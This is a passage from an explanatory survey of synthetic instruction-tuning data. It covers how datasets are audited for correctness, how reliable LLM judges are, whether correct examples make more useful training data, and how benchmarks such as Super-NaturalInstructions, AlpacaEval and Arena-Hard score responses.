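Percentages can also depend on what is counted. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), which presents synthetic office tasks, reports an audit of 100 examples in which 99.8% of the items in the marking schemes were valid. Two items were wrong, so there must have been about a thousand items. If those two belonged to different examples, 2% of the examples had a faulty marking scheme. The audit also applied a stricter test, and in 86% of the examples the task fully matched the workflow it was supposed to represent. Some of the other 14 asked for a simple calculation where the workflow needed a causal analysis, and others left out something the workflow required.

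The table lists the main results. The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better than the formula above for shares close to 0% or 100%.

| Dataset | Sample | Who checked, or how | Share that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 200 | One of the researchers | 54% valid in every field | 47–61% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 200 | The researchers | 56.5% correct | 50–63% |
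| DoG-Instruct | 50 | Search engine, about 1.6 minutes each | 88% without factual errors | 76–94% |
| X-Coder | 150 | Manual inspection | 87.3% with a correct solution | 81–92% |
| Agent-R² | 100 | Manual inspection | 86% fully matching the workflow | 78–91% |
| QUEST, definite answers | 100 | Ten annotators, after a practice round | 100% with a correct final answer | 96–100% |

Generators have certainly become better, but each row of the table reports a different measurement on a different kind of task. The rise from 54% to 100% in the fourth column therefore doesn't show how much the correctness of model-written data improved over the four years.

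Some developers don't publish an error rate. For *Soro* (2026), a Tajik chatbot, native speakers checked a sample of several hundred of the 40,000 synthetic examples for factual accuracy, natural language, tone and traces of other languages. The paper reports only "a low defect rate". The reviewers corrected or removed the faulty examples they found, but about 99% of the dataset was not in the sample.

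### Whether a judge can do the auditing

A model judge, unlike a person, can read an entire dataset, which would remove the sampling error. Developers already use such judges. *CASE* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check random samples of 500 examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2, so that the generator would not be verifying its own work. The paper says the aim was to check consistency, not to prove that every chain of reasoning was correct.

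But reading more examples does nothing to reduce the judge's own mistakes. The 250 hand-labelled examples in the backtranslation study, 50 of them of high quality, give a useful measurement of these. The table turns the precision that Li and colleagues report for each model (the share of its selections that were good) and its recall (the share of the good examples that it selected) into approximate counts:

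| Judge | Precision | Recall | Selected | Good ones selected | Good ones missed | Others selected | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forward model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 10 | 4 or 5 | 45 or 46 | 5 or 6 | 35.7% ± 3.0 |
| Second forward model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 42 | 22 | 28 | 20 | 37.7% ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 52 | 46 | 4 | 6 | 41.0% ± 3.1 |

GPT-4's labels differed from the researcher's on only about 10 of the 250 examples. This is an encouraging result for LLM judges, but the labels measure overall quality, not factual accuracy, and the comparison uses only one person's labels. With only 50 good examples, the 95% interval for GPT-4's recall is also fairly wide, from about 81% to 97%.

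The second forward model shows how an audit by a judge can mislead. It selected 42 of the 250 examples, so an auditor who trusted it would report that 17% were good, close to the correct figure of 20%. But the model misjudged 48 examples. Its total was nearly right because the 20 it wrongly accepted offset most of the 28 good ones it missed.

On other data, these mistakes would not cancel. Suppose that a share π of a dataset is good, and that the judge accepts a share *t* of the good examples and a share *f* of the others. The share it accepts overall is

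$$
q = \pi t + (1-\pi)f
$$

For the second forward model, *t* is 0.44 and *f* is 20/200, or 0.10. On a dataset where 54% of the examples were good, it would accept only 28%. An auditor who knows *t* and *f* can correct for this by solving the equation for π:

$$
\pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f}
$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate version of this idea and notes that most existing methods either treat the judge's verdicts as true or adjust them by rules of thumb.

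The correction needs human labels, because the judge's error rate can't be measured without them. It also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new data, which may not be true. *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German law problems, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer, with 0.5 as the passing score. The model scored 0.60 on answers written by people but 0.00 on answers written by models, with the same expert's grades as the reference in both cases. Most instruction data now consist of model-written answers, so a judge that has passed on human writing needs another test on model-written answers before anyone relies on it here.

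A judge's error rates also depend on who supplied the human labels. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the crowdworkers.

Some evidence suggests that judges are more likely to accept wrong answers than to reject right ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research showing that this tends to happen when the judge has no reference answer, as is normal for instruction data. It also points out that averaging several judges can't remove a mistake they all make. Xie and colleagues compared 110 verdicts from their automatic evaluators with human ones and found only two mistakes, both wrong answers that the evaluators had accepted. Two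 cases are too few to show that evaluators lean toward accepting, but false acceptances are the more harmful error for training data because the wrong answers stay in the dataset.

Judges can also be compared by the models that their selections produce, which avoids these difficulties but may not separate the judges clearly. Li and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on 100 examples chosen by each judge and compared the responses with those of text-davinci-003. The win rates rise with the quality of the judge, and Li and colleagues suggest that better selection explains why their method works. But the ± figures in the table are standard errors, and the 5.3-point gap between the best and worst judge has a standard error of about 4.3 if the two estimates are independent. The win rates are therefore too imprecise to confirm GPT-4's advantage, although it was clearly better at finding good examples.

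### Tasks that a program can check

For code and mathematics, a program can check every example by running the code or recomputing the sum, so nobody needs to read the responses. This is one reason developers like such data. However, when models write the tests too, the tests can also be wrong.

X-Coder checks its examples unusually carefully. For each problem, models write a set of test inputs and several candidate solutions. A program runs every solution on every input, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected answer. The program then picks the solution that does best on half of the tests, giving more weight to larger tests, and uses the other half to confirm the choice. Finally, GPT-5 attempts each problem, and Wu and colleagues drop the problems where it passes no tests, about 37% of them.

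After these checks, about one solution in eight in the audited sample was still wrong. The procedure mainly tests whether models agree with one another, so if most of the candidates make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the expected answer. Mixing models helps a little. On human-written problems with known answers, four solutions from one model gave the right expected output 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for two solutions from each of two models. In another trial on 500 such problems, the selected solution passed all the known tests in 85.0% of cases, close to the human audit's result for synthetic problems. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their checks as proof of correctness.

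Tests also can't fix a badly worded problem, and one in ten of the audited problems was not well defined. Xie and colleagues also found faults when they inspected 50 of their automatically written marking programs at an earlier stage. Two did not run properly, and six departed from the marking scheme. Some of those six checked only the wording of an answer, not whether it was true.

Such programs can't check the responses to most everyday instructions. Even for classification tasks, which make up 22% of the Self-Instruct instructions, someone must supply the right label before a program can compare it with the response. Wang and colleagues print eleven examples that their annotator found valid in every field, chosen to represent the range of the data. A program could fully check perhaps two of them, the vowel count and a function that generates a random password. The other nine include advice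 on finding a cheaper apartment, an email asking a friend for help, and the shoelace instructions.

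## Whether correct examples make better models

Training on the Self-Instruct examples greatly improved GPT-3, although an audit found only 54% of them valid in every part. Developers therefore can't predict from an audit how much a dataset will help. They have to train a model on it and compare scores, and the results sometimes differ from what the audits suggest.

### What usefulness means

The usefulness of a dataset is the change in a base model's score after training on it. For a dataset *D*, a base model *B*, a training recipe *r* and a test *T*, it is

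$$
U(D;\,B,r,T)=\text{score}_T\big(\text{train}_r(B,D)\big)-\text{score}_T(B)
$$

A dataset's usefulness therefore depends on the base model, the training recipe and the test. When Li and colleagues tuned the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA on their backtranslation dataset, the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, rose from 54.8 to 68.5, but its score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, fell from 82.2 to 74.5.

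The base model's starting score also depends on how researchers prompt it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 54.8 when the prompt contained only the question, and 63.4 when it also contained five solved questions. The tuned version scored 59.0 with only the question, which is 4.2 points higher than the base model with the same kind of prompt but 4.4 points lower than the base model with five solved questions.

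### Wrong answers that still teach the task

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 8 and the target is 29, the right answer is 3 × 7 + 8. The answer 3 × 8 + 7 is wrong because it makes 31, but it still demonstrates the rules, since it uses every number once with basic arithmetic.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested whether wrong answers are worth training on. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempt each puzzle 64 times. Then they trained three small base models, either on reasoning traces that reached the target or on traces that followed the rules but missed it. The untuned models solved almost none of the puzzles. Models trained only on wrong answers solved 16% to 21%, and those trained on right answers solved 34% to 38%.

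The tests on MATH, a set of competition problems, also included human-written solutions. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 23% after training on model-written traces. After training on the human solutions, they scored 17% and 19% respectively, no better than the untuned models did with four solved problems in the prompt. Through most of the training run, Gemma-2-2B scored higher with model-written traces that had wrong final answers than with the human solutions.

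Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that model-written text is closer to what the base model would write itself, so the loss starts lower and the model has less unfamiliar style to learn. Scores improved when a model paraphrased the human solutions, which supports this explanation. The second is that a trace with a wrong final answer often contains many correct steps.

The comparison with human solutions changes both style and correctness, so it doesn't show that mistakes are harmless. The Countdown comparison is cleaner because the same model wrote both sets of traces, and the correct ones were about twice as useful. The reported accuracies are the highest test accuracy reached in each run, which slightly inflates the results for every dataset.

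Other experiments in mathematics gave mixed results. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), adding failed attempts to a set of successful ones raised MATH scores by 1.7 points for Mistral-7B and 3.0 for Llama-3-8B, but lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, by 0.6 and 0.8. The additions also increased the set from 39,000 examples to 100,000, so the gains on MATH may have come from its size rather than from the wrong answers. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing wrong answers, or replacing them with rewritten correct ones, made very little difference.

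How much an error harms a model depends heavily on the kind of error. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer's finding that models tolerate many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but suffer from even a few that spoil every later step. Answers unrelated to the question can do even more damage. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrupted training data for three tasks. They reversed the positive and negative labels of Yelp reviews, replaced the answers to reading questions with answers to other questions, and replaced French translations with unrelated French sentences. Separately, they added typing errors to about 10% of the words in some inputs and left the answers unchanged.

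| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | Typing errors in 40% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Reading questions (F1) | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
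| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong answers did much more harm than untidy inputs. The sentiment task has only two labels, so a reversed label trains the model to give the opposite answer, and if half were reversed, the labels would carry no information. The harm was smallest in translation, perhaps because unrelated sentences don't form a pattern that a model could learn in place of the right one.

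However, the individual figures are unreliable, because two of them make no sense as effects of the noise. Llama-2 scored higher on sentiment with 30% of labels reversed (95.1) than with clean data. It scored far lower on reading questions with 30% of answers wrong (52.2) than with 40% wrong.

### Correct examples that add little

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand correct vowel-counting examples, and a developer adds one more. Its answer is right, but the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. The training procedure itself explains why. A model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If *z* is the raw score of the token that actually comes next and *p* is its probability, then

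$$
\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=-(1-p)
$$

How strongly one training step pushes the score upwards depends on the probability. The push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 at 0.99. The extra vowel example still uses part of the training budget that could have gone to a different task.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that correct examples matter in practice. The researchers started with human-written data and had a model generate more instructions in each of five rounds. GPT-5-mini checked and standardised the answers. After each round, they trained a new model from the same starting point on the human data and everything generated so far. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of reasoning questions.

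| Starting model | Before training | Human data only | Human data and five rounds of Self-Instruct | Human data and five rounds of KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

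For all five models, adding Self-Instruct examples to the human data gave a worse result than using the human data alone. The loss was small, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, but it occurred even though a stronger model had checked the answers.

Luo and colleagues think unguided generation produces too many examples of what a model already does well. They analysed Llama-3-8B's answers to GSM8K with a statistical method from educational testing, which infers the skills a student has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Training on the accumulated synthetic data had strengthened some skills that were already strong, such as handling money, and weakened others, such as algebra and scheduling. This diagnosis is rough because a language model labelled the skills each problem requires, and no expert checked the labels.

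Their own method, KITE, directs generation towards a model's weak skills. It also samples several answers to each new instruction and keeps the instructions whose answers disagree moderately, since a question is probably too easy if all the answers agree and too hard if they disagree very widely. The gains depended heavily on targeting weak skills. Without this, Llama-3-8B's average was 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. With the full method, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine rounds, although by less each time.

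Keeping the human data in every round protected these models from model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on model-written text. When the researchers instead retrained Llama-3-8B on its own continuations of encyclopedia text, generated with ordinary sampling, its predictions of real text got worse each round.

### Results from Self-Instruct and backtranslation

The best-known evidence that model-written data are useful comes from Wang and colleagues, who raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 by tuning it on synthetic data that cost about $600. They tested it on 100 items from each of 119 research tasks that the tuned model had not trained on, and scored how much each response overlapped with a reference answer. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI trained on human-written responses with much more human work, scored 40.8 on the same test.

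The low starting point is a big reason the rise was so large. Untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. An untuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters scored 25.7 on the same tasks, which would have left much less room for improvement. GPT-3 could have gained many of its 33 points just by learning to give a short answer and stop, which a model can learn from wrong answers in the right format.

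The ranking of datasets also changed with the test. On the research tasks, GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, the human-made collection those tasks come from, scored 49.5, well above the Self-Instruct model. Training on both datasets raised the score to 51.6. But in Wang and colleagues' own ratings of responses to 252 everyday instructions, the Self-Instruct model beat the one trained on Super-NaturalInstructions by a wide margin. Its share of acceptable responses, including those with minor errors, was only 5% below InstructGPT-001's.

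Adding more data of the same kind beyond 16,000 instructions improved these ratings little, but better responses helped. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, write new responses to the same instructions and inputs, and a model trained on these responses did 10% better in the human ratings. The new responses were presumably correct more often, but they also differed in style and completeness, so correctness may account for only part of the gain.

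In backtranslation the contrast was sharper: uncurated web pairs gave Li and colleagues no improvement at any size, while curated ones kept raising performance as the dataset grew. To compare datasets, they tuned LLaMA-7B on samples of up to 51,200 examples and fitted the win rate *w* to the number of examples *N*:

$$
w=\alpha\log N+C
$$

The coefficient α measures how quickly a model improves as the dataset grows. It was 6.95 for the curated backtranslation data, 4.43 for the human-written OpenAssistant and 1.99 for Alpaca. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds 0.69α, or about 4.8 points for backtranslation and 1.4 for Alpaca. Alpaca-GPT-4, which has Alpaca's instructions but responses by GPT-4, reached 5.40. This again suggests that responses matter a lot when the instructions stay the same.

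GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind all these win rates, so the coefficients measure improvement according to GPT-4. When people compared the final backtranslation model with other models, their preferences roughly matched GPT-4's, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the scaling measurements with human judges. The coefficient α also measures only the slope, so a dataset with a low α can still be the better choice at small sizes if its *C* is higher.

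The curated web pairs did not beat the human-written seed examples when Li and colleagues trained on each alone. Training on both together produced a large improvement, because the seed examples have the style of an assistant and the web pairs cover more subjects.

### When the cleanest data don't win

If correctness predicted usefulness well, a developer could audit several candidate datasets and train on the cleanest. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) tested this idea in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, using two text classification tasks, news topics and sentiment, in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each of the eight combinations of task and language, a model generated one pool of labelled examples, and five selection rules each picked 64 of them. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each selection together with the same 64 human-labelled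 examples.

Another model judged whether the labels were correct. The score after training is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. Both columns are averages over the eight combinations.

| Selection rule | Labels judged correct | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first 64 | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Take the highest quality ratings | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Combine quality, complexity and variety | 86.9% | 0.128 |
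| Reject suspect examples, then choose at random | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Reject suspect examples, then rank the rest | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The cleanest selection came third after training, just behind taking the first 64 examples. A rank correlation summarises how well the two columns agree. It is 1 when both put the rules in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a rule's two ranks and *n* is the number of rules,

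$$
\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(9+1+4+0+4)}{5\times 24}=0.10
$$

Ha Xuan and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each of the eight combinations. The average was 0.04, with four positive and four negative values.

This is weak evidence that correctness and usefulness are unrelated. With only five rules, chance alone gives a single correlation a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of eight correlations a standard deviation of about 0.18. A modest positive relationship could easily produce an average of 0.04. The scores were also very low, and in three of the eight combinations most of the selections gave the same or nearly the same score. When the researchers left those three out, the correlation between the average ranks rose to 0.50, although the selection with the highest quality ratings still beat the cleanest one.

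Each result also comes from a single training run. No human checked the labels, and the tuned model was a small classifier rather than an assistant. The study shows that a cleaner selection can give worse results in a particular run, but not how often this would happen in instruction tuning.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, found a similar problem with quality filters in instruction tuning itself. They took 100,000 examples from each of two large open datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. Llama-3.3-70B rated the instructions and responses, and they kept the 80,000 best-rated examples from the combined pool. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.3 on 14 benchmarks after training on this selection, compared with 48.9 for the unfiltered SmolTalk sample and 48.1 for the unfiltered Tulu sample. The model trained on the filtered selection scored lowest of the three on HumanEval, a programming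 test.

The filter had changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information made up only 12% of the selection, compared with 25% of Tulu and 20% of SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues added 3,000 examples from neglected categories, accepting slightly lower ratings, and the HumanEval score rose from 48.8 to 51.2. That difference is only four of the test's 164 problems, so it is weak evidence of a recovery. The improvement on GSM8K, from 66.6 to 69.5, is stronger evidence because that test is much larger.

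The final version of the method, applied to the full Tulu and SmolTalk datasets, produced 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. For all five base models tested, training on this smaller set gave slightly better average results than training on either original. Quality ratings can therefore help, provided that the filter doesn't remove whole kinds of task.

### Stronger generators are not always better teachers

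One might expect the model that solves problems best to write the most useful training data. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, tested this with a benchmark called AgoraBench. Six generators received the same prompts and seed data and each wrote 10,000 examples per setting. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset with no filtering. They measured usefulness as the performance gap recovered:

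$$
\text{PGR}=100\times\frac{\text{score}(\text{trained})-\text{score}(\text{base})}{\text{score}(\text{reference})-\text{score}(\text{base})}
$$

The reference is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same base model, reportedly on more than 10 million examples. A value of 50 means the synthetic data recovered half of Meta's improvement, and a negative value means training made the model worse. The table gives averages over mathematics, programming and general instruction-following.

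| Generator | Own problem-solving score | PGR, writing new examples | PGR, writing responses only | PGR, improving existing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 |

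GPT-4o was the best generator overall, but across all the settings, Kim and colleagues found no strong relationship between a model's own problem-solving scores and the usefulness of its data. For example, when the generators wrote new programming examples, the smallest Llama recovered 55.7% of the gap and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 23.4%.

The researchers then tried to predict the data's usefulness from judges' ratings of the responses, the difficulty and variety of the instructions, how surprising the responses were to the base model, and the generator's problem-solving score. Together, these measures explained about a third of the variation in PGR (*R*² = 0.325), so what makes data useful can be partly measured. The study used only one base model, and the researchers caution that the ranking of the generators might change with larger datasets.

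*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 models as teachers by having each respond to the same 100,000 instructions and tuning five small base models on the responses. Larger models were often worse teachers than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every base model, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B.

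Xu and colleagues suspect that the responses of large models are sometimes too hard for small ones to learn from. They propose discounting the quality of a generator's responses by the base model's average loss on them. This measure predicted usefulness better than almost all the alternatives they tried. Their explanation fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that models learn more easily from text close to their own. Base models also tended to learn unusually well from generators in the same family.

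GPT-4 did badly as a source of training responses in a comparison on a second set of 100,000 instructions. A 4-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.7 on two benchmarks when trained on GPT-4's responses, compared with 16.2 when trained on responses from Qwen2.5-72B. The gap may reflect the benchmarks more than the training data, because GPT-4's responses were shorter and Xu and colleagues suggest that the judges preferred longer ones.

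Selecting among one generator's responses made less difference than changing the generator. For each instruction, Xu and colleagues drew five responses from Gemma-2-9B and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. The 4-billion-parameter Llama averaged 13.9 after training on the best responses, 13.8 on ordinary samples and 12.0 on the worst, so avoiding bad responses seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

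### What a fair comparison holds constant

Because usefulness depends on the base model, the recipe and the test, a difference between two datasets means something only if everything else stays the same:

- **The base model.** SmolTalk beat Tulu on Llama-3.1-8B, by 51.4 to 50.3, but lost to it on Qwen2.5-3B, by 47.6 to 48.7. Djuhera and colleagues used the same training and evaluation set-up for both datasets, so only a comparison on several base models can support a general claim that one is better.
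- **The amount of training.** If two models each make two passes over their data, the one with the larger dataset gets more updates. Li and colleagues avoided this by giving every dataset of a given size the same number of steps and the same batch size.
- **The rest of the data.** To compare generators of responses, researchers need the same instructions, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments. To compare selection rules, they need the same pool and the same number of selected examples, as in Ha Xuan and colleagues' study. Any other data in the mixture must match too.
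- **The test and the way of using it.** Both models need the same prompts, the same judge and the same rule for deciding when to stop training. Choosing the best point of each run by its test score inflates the results, and by more for a run whose scores fluctuate more.
- **The treatment of chance.** Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much scores vary without any change in the data. Luo and colleagues averaged three. The size of the test matters as well: at a score near 50%, HumanEval's 164 problems give a standard error of about 4 points.

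Using the same training recipe for every dataset can still favour one of them. A learning rate that suits long, varied responses may be too high or too low for short ones, and Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best weighting of prompt and response tokens varied by dataset. For a more careful comparison, researchers can tune the recipe for each dataset with the same budget, choose the settings on separate validation prompts, and run the test only after the settings are final.

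## What fixed instruction-following benchmarks measure

Whether a dataset looks useful depends on how the test scores responses. Researchers score a response in five main ways: they measure its word overlap with a reference answer, ask people to grade it, have a judge compare it with another model's response, run a program that checks stated constraints, or have a judge go through a list of criteria. These methods measure different things, so training that raises a model's score under one can lower it under another.

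### Overlap with a reference answer

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 language tasks with written instructions, including 119 English tasks set aside for testing. Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's score on these 119 research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9.

The scoring rule is ROUGE-L, which Self-Instruct's overlap filter also uses. ROUGE-L is twice the number of words that match in order, divided by the total number of words in both texts. The benchmark score is the average over all test items, multiplied by 100.

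This rule needs no judge, but it is sensitive to phrasing. If the reference is "positive" and a model answers "The sentiment is positive", this correct answer scores only 2/5 = 0.40. In a grammar correction task, a model that returns "She go to school every day" unchanged scores 10/12 = 0.83 against the reference "She goes to school every day". Wang, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that copying the input can score well in rewriting and error correction.

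Their baselines included a program that pasted each item's input back as the answer. It scored 14.2, about twice as much as untuned GPT-3 without examples. When they put two worked examples in each prompt, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0, higher than the 39.9 of the Self-Instruct model without examples. The two set-ups may differ in other details, but the comparison supports the suspicion that much of the gain from Self-Instruct came from learning the form of an answer, which two examples can also show. A model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, a rough estimate of the ceiling.

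### Grades from people

Everyday requests rarely have one right answer to compare with. Wang and colleagues wrote 252 such instructions, on subjects from email to programming, and graded the models' responses themselves on four levels:

- A: valid and satisfying
- B: acceptable, with minor errors or imperfections
- C: relevant, but with significant errors
- D: irrelevant or completely invalid

The share of responses with an A or B can then serve as the score. To see how far the grades depend on the grader, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two graders agree on a share *p<sub>o</sub>* of the responses and would agree on a share *p<sub>e</sub>* by chance, then

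$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}
$$

The kappa was 0.57. If both graders had used the four levels equally often, they would have agreed 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean that they gave the same grade about 68% of the time. The kappa for whether a response was acceptable at all was higher, at 0.75, so some of the disagreement was only about degree.

The test is also small. The Self-Instruct model's 5-point deficit against InstructGPT-001 corresponds to about 13 of the 252 responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger test would require more grading for every new model, and this work is the main reason developers turned to judges.

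### A judge's preference

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts represent what people asked a public demo of the Alpaca model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline responses and acts as the judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the baseline response and the tested model's response in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage.

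MT-Bench is smaller but tests follow-up requests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 two-turn questions, which cover eight categories. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge can compare two models' answers or score each answer on its own. Scoring answers separately is more practical with many models but can miss small differences between answers.

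Zheng and colleagues also tested what else affects a judge's verdict:

- **Order.** They showed judges two similar answers from GPT-3.5, then swapped them. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%.
- **Padding.** They lengthened 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, and GPT-4 did so twice.
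- **Wrong answers.** In 20 trials with mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times. With a reference solution to consult, it did so only 3 times.

These judges date from 2023, and current ones presumably make fewer such mistakes. But the trials show why a preference score does not measure correctness, because the judge may fail to identify the right answer and may choose a response for other reasons.

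Arena-Hard tests models on difficult requests. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. They then dropped prompts with fewer than six and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

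For each of these 500 prompts, the judge first writes its own answer. It then compares the tested model's response with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and does so again with the order reversed. A Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a strength β for each model, such that

$$
P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}
$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model whose β is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance.

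### How AlpacaEval controls for length

Judges tend to favour long responses. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. One sentence in the prompt could therefore move the same model many places up or down a ranking.

To correct for this, the researchers fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a tested model *m*, a baseline model *b*, their responses *z<sub>m</sub>* and *z<sub>b</sub>*, and a prompt *x*, the predicted probability that *m* wins is

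$$
q=\sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\right)
$$

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>) turns any number into a probability and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, φ measures how much the judge's choice depends on length, and the tanh function makes each additional bit of length count for less. In the third, γ<sub>*x*</sub> is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ values allow one model to cope better with difficult prompts than the other.

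The length-controlled win rate leaves out the second term and averages over the prompts:

$$
\text{LC win rate}=100\times\frac{1}{805}\sum_x\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)
$$

Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes responses one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives the wordier model a raw win rate of 65%. Without the length term, its win rate is 50%.

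The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places in the ranking.

The correction removes the average advantage of longer responses, but some sensitivity to length remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that varying the length of one model's responses moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Part of this variation may be justified, since a very short response can leave out something the user needs, but the regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding.

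Other biases remain, including a bias toward lists and toward the judge's own writing. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer could add such features to the regression, and Arena-Hard has an option that does this for length, headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this adjustment, but with it the detailed version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, 39.8 against 41.7. Adjusting for style does not correct scores for false statements that the judge missed.

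### Constraints that a program can check

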